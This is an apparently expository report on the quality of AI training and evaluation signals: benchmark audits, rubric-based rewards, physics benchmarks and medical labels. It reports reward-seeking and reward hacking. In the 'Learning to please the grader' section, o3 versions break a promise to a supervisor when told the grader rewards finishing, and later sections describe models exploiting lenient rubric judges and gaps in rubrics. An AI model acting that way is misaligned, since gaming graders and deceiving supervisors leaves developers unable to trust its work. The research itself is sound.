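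Many faults got through. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. They concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
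|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
| Tests check for things the task didn't ask for | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In two tasks, a model could follow the description exactly and still fail. In one, the tests required a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned. In the other, the original fix had solved three problems, but the description covered only one.

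The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. The overall share could be higher, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. Choosing tasks this way helps find tests that reject correct work, but it tends to miss tests that pass incomplete work.

The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. The tasks came from public projects, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fixes or exact details for some of them. A model that had memorized the name get_annotation could pass a test that an equally good programmer who didn't know the name would fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro.

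OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after finding that about 30% of the new set's 731 public tasks were faulty too. Models did more of the checking this time. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, then agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. This process found 200 faulty tasks. In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks and found 249 faulty. Both totals leave out any faulty tasks that the filter missed. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass, which were the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the full set, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Such tests are especially harmful in training because they reward unfinished work.

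Engineers made more than 7,000 individual reviews across the two sets. The agents reduced the number of tasks people had to examine in the second audit, but they were too lenient to replace the engineers. A developer with tens of thousands of training tasks can't afford to have five engineers review each one, and will probably train on many tasks with faults that nobody has found.

### Learning to please the grader

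Fixing a grader stops a particular trick from earning a reward, but the model may already have learned to look for whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. Unlike reward hacking, it can produce excellent, honest work, as long as the model expects the grader to reward such work. The score then doesn't distinguish this model from one that is trying to do what its developers intended.

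To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what two copies of a model believed about their graders by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. If each copy then did what its grader was said to reward, the model was reward-seeking.

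The researchers tested versions of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
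|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Tests with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, showed a similar trend. Over the same training run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and OpenAI's leaders, while their choices between users and leaders changed much less. The trend was weaker in some programming tests than in others. The researchers examined other explanations, including that later versions were better at remembering the documents, and found that none accounted for the change.

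Rewarding cheating seems to make models more sensitive to graders in general, though how much depends on the model. In tests of models that other researchers had trained to reward hack, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after this training for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

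Adding more tasks with accurate checkers may not remove this habit, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards still earns the full reward. Developers need tests in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what they want, and these are hard to automate fully. A language model wrote the thousands of documents for this study, but the researchers checked every underlying scenario by hand to ensure it described only what the grader rewarded. If the documents had described AI models following the grader, the model being tested could have copied that behavior.

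## Scoring criteria written by experts and applied by models

With a rubric, a model can score work that no program can check, such as a legal memo. The idea comes from marking students' work, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. An expert writes the criteria for a question once, and the judging model then applies them without the expert's help. If a rubric has ten criteria and the model in training writes 16 answers to the question, the judging model makes 160 decisions each time the question comes up.

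### From criteria to a score

An answer's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets:

score = (sum of weights of the criteria the answer meets) / (sum of all positive weights)

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so an answer that meets it loses points. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also raises any score below 0 to 0.

Suppose a business owner has sold a van for $30,000. The firm paid $50,000 for it and has recorded $35,000 of depreciation, so the van was worth $15,000 in the accounts. The owner asks how the sale will appear in a cash flow statement that starts from net income. An accountant might write these five criteria:

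| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the firm made a gain of $15,000 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Subtracts the gain from net income under operating activities | 5 | Yes | No |
| Shows the full $30,000 under investing activities | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that the subtraction avoids counting the gain twice | 1 | No | No |
| Assures the owner that no tax is due on the gain | −3 | No | Yes |

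The positive weights add up to 14. Answer A scores 13/14, or 0.93, and answer B scores (5 + 3 − 3)/14, or 0.36. Neither answer is perfect, but training can still favour A, whereas a pass-or-fail test that both failed would teach the model nothing. The fourth criterion doesn't affect this comparison because both answers fail it.

Even a clear criterion takes judgment to apply. Rao and Callison-Burch send the judge model each criterion in a separate request, so that a good result on one criterion doesn't affect its verdicts on the others. They tested this on college students' chemistry answers, which people had marked against 27 criteria. Gemini 3 Flash matched the human marks on 78.0% of decisions, or 80.7% when the prompt included five marked examples. On reports about AI research, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.53.

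### Training on rubric scores

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on scores like these in medicine and science. They work for Scale AI, which sells expert annotation, but they had models rather than experts write most of their rubrics. For about 20,000 questions in each field, they gave GPT-4o or o3-mini the question and a reference answer and had it write 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

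A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini judged them. The researchers tried two ways of turning the judgments into a reward. In the first, they used the weighted formula, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the second, they showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10.

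The single rating worked better overall. Compared with training on ratings without a rubric, it raised scores in relative terms by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by doctors, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. One generic list of criteria for every question worked less well because it missed what mattered in each case.

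A further experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and another 1,000 for testing, which made it possible to compare the models' rubrics with the doctors':

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctor-written rubric | 34.8% |
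| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Either a reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Rubrics written by models were as useful as those written by doctors, but only when the models had a good answer to work from. Gunjal and colleagues treat the reference answer as a stand-in for expert supervision, so this method may change what experts write but still require them.

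GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and scored the HealthBench answers, so some of the improvement could come from the trained model learning what GPT-4o mini scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, since its questions have known answers.

### What models leave out

Models often miss the most important criteria when they have no reference answer. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers that were likely to fool a judge, for instance because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote two to ten criteria for each question without seeing the answers. Seven models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves and with the expert's.

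Gemini 3 Pro picked the better answer 57.3% of the time with no rubric, 60.4% with a rubric it wrote itself and 82.5% with one written by an expert. Across the seven models, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the experts' rubrics than with the models' own. Having a model write 32 rubrics for a question instead of 4 didn't help.

In one example, a user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries to the format used by the database MongoDB, and "to handle all the cases". No one can realistically do that. The expert's criteria required an answer to admit this, state which queries it supported and write code for those. The model's criteria were based on the literal request and also required particular software libraries that the user had never mentioned. As a result, the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything over one that admitted its limits.

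Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The expert wanted the user to be asked for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that made up a rate of 3% won. In both cases, the request didn't include the most important criterion, and writing it required noticing a problem with the question.

Five automatic methods recovered 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria the methods produced matched nothing on the experts' lists. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinated. That is too harsh, because the experts listed only essential requirements, so some of the unmatched criteria may have been reasonable.

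A wrong verdict can come from a bad rubric or from a judge that misapplies a good one. To separate these errors, Zhang and colleagues had people and Gemini judge 100 of the pairs with both kinds of rubric:

| Who applied the rubric | Expert's rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% correct | 61% correct |
| Gemini | 83% correct | 54% correct |

Replacing the expert's rubric with Gemini's lowered performance by about 30 points, whether people or Gemini applied it. Having Gemini apply a rubric instead of people lowered performance by 7 to 9 points, and some of that drop could be chance because there were only 100 pairs. The researchers chose pairs that were hard to judge, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions, but the result supports having experts write the criteria and models apply them.

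A judge can still go wrong with a good rubric. In one of the remaining errors, the expert required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that an answer supplied only a patch, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Adding up separate verdicts on each criterion prevents this kind of override, but an answer can still make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting others. In the van example, an answer whose only mistake was not subtracting the gain could score as much as 9/14, or 0.64.

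### Testing criteria on real answers

The models in *RubricBench* mostly wrote their criteria from the question alone. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) tried to get better rubrics from a model by testing each criterion on actual answers. They work for Handshake AI, which supplies expert annotators to AI developers.

For each question, they collected five answers from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and three from a weak one, a Llama model with 8 billion weights. GPT-5.1 then wrote five separate rubrics, and a judge applied every criterion to the eight answers. The main signal was the gap in pass rates:

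gap = pass rate of the strong model's answers − pass rate of the weak model's answers

If four of the five strong answers and one of the three weak ones meet a criterion, the gap is 0.80 − 0.33, or 0.47. A criterion that every answer meets has a gap of zero and can't help to rank them. A negative gap suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average gap, then adds criteria in four steps:

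1. It takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
2. It splits the question into separate requirements and covers any that are missing.
3. It has the model write deliberately bad answers. A reviewer model that can't see the rubric lists their faults, and Rubricon adds criteria for faults the rubric would have missed.
4. It has the model write an answer that meets every criterion. The reviewer lists what a good answer would still need, and Rubricon adds criteria for that.

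Finally, it removes criteria with a gap below −0.10 and criteria that an evasive or weak answer could meet. The researchers ran the adding and pruning steps twice.

To test Rubricon's rubrics, eight newer or different models answered each question, and their answers were ranked once with Rubricon's rubric and once with an expert's. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed. The average correlation between Rubricon's rankings and the experts' was 0.428 on four collections of questions about professional, consumer and medical matters. The best alternative, a method called RRD, reached 0.393.

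A single draft from GPT-5.1 scored 0.359, so the whole process added about 0.07. Choosing the best of five drafts added almost nothing. The largest gain in the first round came from writing bad answers and looking for faults the rubric had missed. On two of the collections, Rubricon also received experts' reasoning or sample answers, and its highest correlation, 0.516, was on one of these. On the difficult pairs from *RubricBench*, its rubrics agreed with people only 59.8% of the time, even when the two scores were clearly different.

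Tkachenko and colleagues also used the rubrics to train a Qwen model with 9 billion weights on 1,204 HealthBench questions, then scored it on 500 others using the doctors' criteria. Its score was 20.5% higher than before training. It was also 4.5%, or about 3 points out of 100, higher than the score of the same model trained with RRD's rubrics. The team didn't train a version with the doctors' own rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse a model does when trained with the automatic ones.

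They recommend that experts always review and improve the generated rubrics, which they say still takes far less time than writing them from scratch. Handshake AI benefits if developers follow this advice, but the correlations also support it.

Rubrics that experts have already written can also help models write rubrics for new questions. In *RubricRAG* (2026), models wrote rubrics closer to the experts' when they could see expert rubrics for similar questions. But a closer match didn't always lead to better judgments of answers.

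### What a correlation of 0.43 means

Here is one pair of rankings of eight answers with a correlation of 0.43:

| Expert's rubric | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's rubric | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6 |

When there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6D / (n³ − n), where n is the number of answers and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here n is 8 and D is 48, so the correlation is 1 − 288/504, or about 0.43. The rubrics put 18 of the 28 pairs of answers in the same order, compared with an average of 14 for random rankings. The model's rubric puts the expert's fourth choice first.

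That looks poor, but the fair comparison, as with other labels, is with a second expert, whose rubric would probably differ too. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) gives a formula for the limit that such differences set. A marker who makes as many random errors as a typical person should have a correlation with the target scores of:

√(reliability of one person's scores × reliability of the target scores)

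Reliability here is the correlation between two equally good, independent sets of scores. If the target is also one person's scores, the two reliabilities are the same and the limit is the correlation between two people. Rubricon would be almost as good as a second expert if two experts' rubrics typically had a correlation of 0.45, but far behind if they had a correlation of 0.80.

To find out whether rankings depend on who writes the rubric, researchers would need two experts to write rubrics independently for the same questions, then compare the resulting rankings. Zhang and colleagues came close by having two annotators write each rubric separately, but a senior reviewer merged the two versions, and the team doesn't report how much they overlapped.

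Other studies measured agreement on easier tasks than writing a rubric. For *PRBench* (2025), experts in law and finance reviewed criteria written by other experts and found 93.9% of them justified. But two experts can write very different lists of criteria and still approve all of each other's. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), doctors applying the same criteria to the same medical answers agreed only 55% to 75% of the time.

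The closest comparison with Rubricon's figure comes from language testing. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) analyses the scores that 80 trained raters gave to 140 speech samples from language learners. Although all the raters used the same criteria, the average correlation between two raters was only 0.393. The average correlation between one rater and the mean of all 80 was higher, at about 0.6, so each rater's scores reflected something real but with a lot of noise.

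A correlation of 0.428 is therefore compatible with a useful rubric, but it doesn't show that the rubric is as good as an expert's. Speech samples may be harder or easier to rank than models' answers. A correlation also can't show whether rubrics differ randomly or because of a systematic error, such as regularly leaving out whether a request is feasible, and systematic errors do more harm in training.

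Some of the disagreement may also come from the experts. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded the chemistry questions from one collection because the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision.

Rubrics written by a model also vary. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a model wrote three rubrics for each programming task. Scores for the same piece of work varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated judgments with one rubric. A developer who wants a steadier score should therefore average scores across several rubrics before adding more judgments with each one.

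A correlation also doesn't show which requirements two rubrics share. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* by having GPT-5.6 Terra edit its answers to 105 HealthBench questions. When it changed its answers as little as possible to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric, they hardly improved by the doctors' criteria. Edits based on Claude Opus 5's rubrics corrected a net 11% of the answers' failures on the doctors' criteria, and edits based on two other models' rubrics produced no statistically significant improvement. But when the edits made answers fail the model-written criteria, the answers also stopped meeting 55% to 70% of the doctors' criteria they had previously met.

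In the reverse test, meeting the doctors' criteria also did little to raise scores on the models' rubrics. The two kinds of rubric seem to share basic requirements that good answers already meet, but differ on how to improve a good answer. Two doctors' rubrics might differ in the same way, but Skalnes and colleagues didn't test this. Their finding may also explain why Rubricon's training worked. The Qwen model was much weaker than GPT-5.6 Terra, so it probably still had many of the shared basics to learn.

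### Full marks for bad answers

Gaps in a rubric do more harm in training than in ranking, because the model being trained can learn to exploit them. In an example from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for the capital of France answers that it is Paris, in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the city gives that answer full marks.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, who also work for Scale AI, separated the effect of such gaps from that of judging errors. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on medical and science rubrics, then had three stronger models check the judge's decisions.

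When GPT-4o mini was the judge, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, it increasingly gave the trained model credit for criteria the model hadn't met. Early in the medical training run, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. The trained model's HealthBench score rose at first, then fell by a quarter of that gain. With a better judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

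The most common mistake, in about a third of cases, was giving credit for a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. Experts can prevent many of these errors by putting one requirement in each criterion. Developers can also check for such errors during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different model family regrades answers to a separate set of questions every 20 steps to measure how much the training judge overrates them.

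A better judge didn't fix the gaps in the rubrics. Judges that used the rubric still preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains came on criteria that checked whether an answer included something, and no criterion had a negative weight. Adding claims could therefore raise the score, and a false or irrelevant claim didn't lower it unless another criterion happened to cover it.

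Yang and colleagues try to find such gaps before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, has one model write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. If the judge gives the answer full marks and another model confirms the fault, a third model revises the rubric. RubricArmor accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. It repeats this for up to seven rounds.

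Across nine sets of paired answers, RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better answer 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best alternative and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria. When the attacking model only described possible faults without writing an answer, accuracy fell to 71.69%. This fits with Rubricon's largest gain, which also came from writing bad answers and looking for what the rubric had missed.

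Yang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen models, and RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On one test that adjusts for length, it raised the smallest model's win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best alternative. The other two models gained less. The researchers used GPT-4.1 for scoring and didn't directly measure whether the trained models exploited their rubrics less.

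RubricArmor depends on models to recognise a bad answer, so a mistake by the model that confirms faults can end up in the rubric. It also can't repair a gap if none of its models detects that an answer is wrong. An expert reviewing a rubric should therefore read some of the answers that get full marks, as well as the criteria.

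## Physics: questions that few people can write or check

Writing a physics question may take a physicist a week, although a program can often check the answer in a second. Hardly anyone outside the physicist's speciality can tell whether the solution is right.

### One question, from idea to trial

More than 50 physicists wrote the 71 research questions described in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025). Each physicist had at least an hour's introduction to language models, then wrote a problem based on their own research and a solution, often more detailed than a journal article. The writer and the organisers usually revised the draft at least three times, and up to ten times for the most complex problems. Researchers in closely related areas then reviewed it, other physicists checked the algebra, and a science writer edited the text. Each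 question took an average of more than 40 hours of expert time.

The team published one example question, about quantum computers, whose basic units, qubits, are easily disturbed. An easier opening part describes four qubits prepared as two entangled pairs, with one error-prone operation per pair. Each operation goes wrong with probability p, in one of 15 equally likely ways. The model has to find the fidelity, which measures how closely the result matches the intended state on a scale from 0 to 1.

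It is tempting to answer (1 − p)², the chance that neither operation goes wrong. But three of the 15 errors leave an entangled pair exactly as it was, so only 12 do any damage:

fidelity = (1 − 12p/15)²

If p is 0.1, the fidelity is about 0.846, not 0.81. The full question adds a fifth qubit for detecting errors, and its answer is a long formula with powers of p up to the fifth. The physicists chose complicated answers because many results in physics are simple values such as 0, 1/2 or π, which a model can guess. They also made sure a web search wouldn't find the answers.

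The last step is a trial against current models. Zhu and colleagues gave each model five attempts:

| Model | Opening part solved | Full question solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, able to run code | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A question that every model fails can still be useful in a test, since later models may solve it. Reinforcement learning needs a mix of successes and failures, so the full question would have suited GPT-5 with code, and the opening part would have suited Gemini. A physicist can split one question into parts to get training tasks at several levels of difficulty.

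### Why a clever outsider can't check the answer

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions from 2023, measured how much specialist knowledge matters. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, then other experts and skilled people from outside the field tried to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they identified afterwards. The outsiders got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average.

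A developer therefore can't replace a physicist with a bright graduate and a search engine, at least not if the graduate has only half an hour per question. The experts' score also shows that one expert's answer isn't reliable enough to serve as a gold label. GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers most often report, keeps only the 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. When both experts agree with the writer, the answer key is much less likely to be wrong, though the rule also discards sound questions that one expert got wrong.

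Models soon overtook the experts on GPQA. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. An outsider using a current model would probably score much higher than 34%, but would still have trouble telling when the model was wrong.

### How hard questions collect wrong answers

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 contributors wrote questions in over a hundred subjects, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. Expert reviewers saw a question only after leading models had failed to answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, and the final exam has 2,500.

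This kind of trial raises the share of questions that have a wrong answer in the key. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, the trial removes those and leaves 190. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions also remain, because a correct solution doesn't match the key. The share with wrong answers rises from 5% to about 21%. If the models solve 95% of the sound questions, slightly more than half of the remaining questions have wrong answers. Reviewers therefore have to check more carefully as models improve.

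Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article reports that an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research. Scale AI, one of the exam's organisers, later found an error rate of 18% in its own check.

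Those audits did not cover physics, but in *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam for the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside experts examined each question, models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the repairs changed only the explanation, so these figures don't show that nearly three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

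Among questions that didn't pass the first check, only 30% of the physics problems were clearly well posed, compared with over 92% in mathematics. Most of the other physics problems were uncertain rather than wrong. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) suggest a possible reason in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*: physicists often don't state the range in which an approximation holds, while mathematicians spell out such conditions.

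One of the repaired questions concerned an exciton, an electron bound to the hole it left behind in a material. The writer of the original solution confused three kinds of energy and got a negative value for one that must be positive. The experts corrected this value to 0.5 electronvolts (eV), which gives binding energies of 2 eV at the first level and 0.08 eV at the third. These match the standard formula for a very thin material, 0.5/(n − 1/2)², where n is the level. A program could have flagged the negative sign, but someone who knew the physics had to work out which energies the writer had confused.

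On the questions whose wording or answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Some of that rise may be because the experts could see the models' answers while deciding on corrections. Zhai and colleagues also found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the questions. A developer with few physicists could therefore have them first check the questions on which several models confidently disagree with the answer key.

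### Research-level tests

Physicists have since written several sets of harder questions. This table gives launch scores from Chung and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues. It also gives more recent results from *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) and *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026).

| Set | Writers | Checking method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPBench, 11 research-level problems | Physicists at two US universities | A program runs the model's formula | o1: 18% (February 2025) |
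| CritPt, 71 questions | More than 50 physicists | A program compares numbers, formulas or code | GPT-5.6 Sol: 32% (September 2026) |
| FrontierScience, 60 public research questions | 45 scientists, for physics, chemistry and biology | GPT-5 applies a ten-point rubric | GPT-5.2: 25% (January 2026) |
| TheoPhysEval, 50 problems | A team including the physicist Suvrat Raju | Comparison with a verifiable final answer | GPT-6 Astra: 98% (October 2026) |

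The TPBench and FrontierScience scores come from old models, so they are weak evidence of how current models perform. For FrontierScience, OpenAI also discarded or rewrote questions that its own models did well on, which biases the test against those models. Each question was meant to take a researcher at least three to five hours, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure how well people do on them.

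The two recent results are harder to reconcile. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 32% on CritPt, according to Sous, yet it solved nearly all of TheoPhysEval for less than $3 per problem. A typical TheoPhysEval problem would take a world expert about a day or less. CritPt may be harder, and tools may explain part of the gap. On TheoPhysEval, Astra could search the literature and run code, and similar tools raised GPT-5's score on CritPt from 5.7% to 12.6%.

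Faulty tests may also explain the low scores. Sous worked on an audit in which physicists at Yale regraded models' answers. The audit found that leading physics benchmarks had broken evaluations and were close to being solved, so low scores on such tests are weak evidence that current models can't do the physics.

### What a program can check

In TPBench, the model gives its final formula as a short Python function. A program runs this function and the expert's on the same inputs and compares the results, so two formulas can look different and still match. One of the easier problems asks for the frequency of a photon, a particle of light, after it bounces off an electron at rest:

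ω = 1 / (ħ/E + ħ(1 − cos θ)/(mc²))

Here E is the photon's original energy, θ is the angle through which it turns, m is the electron's mass, c is the speed of light and ħ is a constant of quantum physics. If a model writes 1 + cos θ by mistake, a test only at 90 degrees would miss the error, because cos θ is zero there and both formulas give the same result.

A physicist would also test the limiting case of 0 degrees, where the photon carries straight on and should keep all its energy. If it starts with 511 kiloelectronvolts, the correct formula gives 511 and the wrong one gives about 170. This check doesn't require an answer key, but the person doing it has to know what should happen at 0 degrees.

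A program can also check units. Both terms in the brackets are in seconds. If the model left out c², it would be adding seconds to square metres per second, which makes no sense. But a wrong sign or a missing factor of two doesn't change the units, so this check wouldn't catch the 1 + cos θ mistake.

Simulation is another way to check a formula. For the two entangled pairs, a program could draw random errors with p = 0.1 and count how often the qubits end up in the intended state. In 10,000 runs, the result would typically be within about 0.004 of the true value, 0.846, which is easily close enough to rule out the tempting answer of 0.81. But the simulation assumes the same 15 equally likely errors as the question, so it can't show whether a real quantum computer behaves that way.

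Some answers are still hard to compare automatically. For example, physicists can describe the same curved spacetime in infinitely many coordinate systems, and each gives a different-looking formula. Chung and colleagues left out problems whose final answers contained tensors, derivatives, integrals or descriptions of curved spacetime. Tests that rely on automatic checking therefore leave out a good deal of theoretical physics.

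### A right answer from a wrong derivation

Suppose a question asks for the radius of a black hole that doesn't rotate. The correct answer is 2GM/c², where M is its mass and G is the gravitational constant. A model might reason that light can only just escape from this radius, and set its kinetic energy equal to the energy needed to escape:

½mc² = GMm/r, so r = 2GM/c²

The answer is right only because two errors in the derivation happen to cancel. The formula for kinetic energy doesn't apply to light, and Newton's law of gravity doesn't hold near a black hole. If the model used Newton's theory to work out how much the Sun bends starlight, it would get half the true angle.

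A program that compares only final formulas would give this derivation full marks, and reinforcement learning would then make the faulty reasoning more likely. Chung and colleagues found a real example in an answer from o1. Its incorrect expressions contained a product equal to zero, which would have made the whole result zero. The model made up a rule for keeping the terms separate and still reached the right answer, which it had probably guessed or memorized.

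Grading the steps can catch a correct answer reached by the wrong method. In a FrontierScience question about plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles, the rubric gives separate points for the general formula and for recovering the known result for a cold plasma. An answer needs seven of the ten points to pass. If a rubric for the black hole question gave two points for the radius and eight for deriving it from Einstein's equations, the Newtonian answer would get two points and fail. A sound derivation with a mistake in the last line could still pass.

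Grading each step takes more expert work because a physicist has to write out the steps and allow for other valid methods. The judge also has to follow the argument. Chung and colleagues gave GPT-4o the expert's solution and had it grade answers from A to D. Nearly a fifth of the answers it gave an A failed the program's check, often because GPT-4o couldn't determine whether two complicated formulas were equivalent. Its grades were reasonable for undergraduate problems but unreliable for the hardest ones. Newer models would probably do better.

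Algebra software can do some of this checking. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (2025), a model checked about eight steps per solution, usually by writing a short algebra program. This made the model better at identifying correct solutions, but it also penalised some correct steps that were too advanced for the software.

### Where training still needs a physicist

Training takes far more questions than testing. Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 questions for science. Writing that many to CritPt's standard, at 40 hours each, would take 800,000 hours, or a year's work for about 400 physicists.

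Published research is another source of questions. *PRL-Bench* (2026) builds tasks from physics papers and has experts check that each task is consistent with its source. This saves physicists from inventing a problem and working out its solution, but a model may already have been trained on the paper.

Experiments could provide rewards that don't depend on an answer key. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes plans by the company Periodic Labs to have models test ideas in increasingly realistic simulators, then in a physical laboratory. Experiments are much slower and more expensive than running code. In biology, one experiment can take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, while a model can attempt a programming task 64 times for very little money.

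For problems that end in a number or formula, current models can probably write most of the solutions, and programs can compare the answers. Physicists still have to choose worthwhile problems, state the assumptions and pick the limiting cases for the checker. The audits show that they also have to decide what is correct when a model's answer differs from the answer key.

Open-ended research needs more of physicists' judgment. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), models attempt whole research projects, and physicists write a rubric for each project, covering the physics, the work itself and how the model presents it. Sous argues that the hardest part of physics is often deciding which calculation is worth doing. In 1983, Robert Laughlin explained a puzzling effect in systems of many electrons by guessing the form of their shared quantum state, because calculating it directly was impossible. A program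 could check calculations based on such a guess, but a physicist would have to judge whether the guess was promising.

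## Medical diagnosis: labels on which doctors disagree

Whether a diagnosis is right depends on facts about the patient's body that doctors may learn weeks later or never. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, at a Boston clinic. To establish what each of 98 patients had, three internists reviewed the patient's records, including test results, scans and specialists' notes, eight weeks after the visit. A diagnostic test had confirmed the diagnosis in 46 cases. The other 52 labels rested on a doctor's judgment, partly because many minor complaints clear up before anyone has a reason to test for them.

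The final diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's work. Two doctors may both diagnose asthma, but one may order a needless scan and explain the inhaler so badly that the patient never uses it. Anyone annotating a consultation must also judge the doctor's questions, choice of tests and explanation, and no laboratory result can settle whether those were good.

### One photograph, four answers

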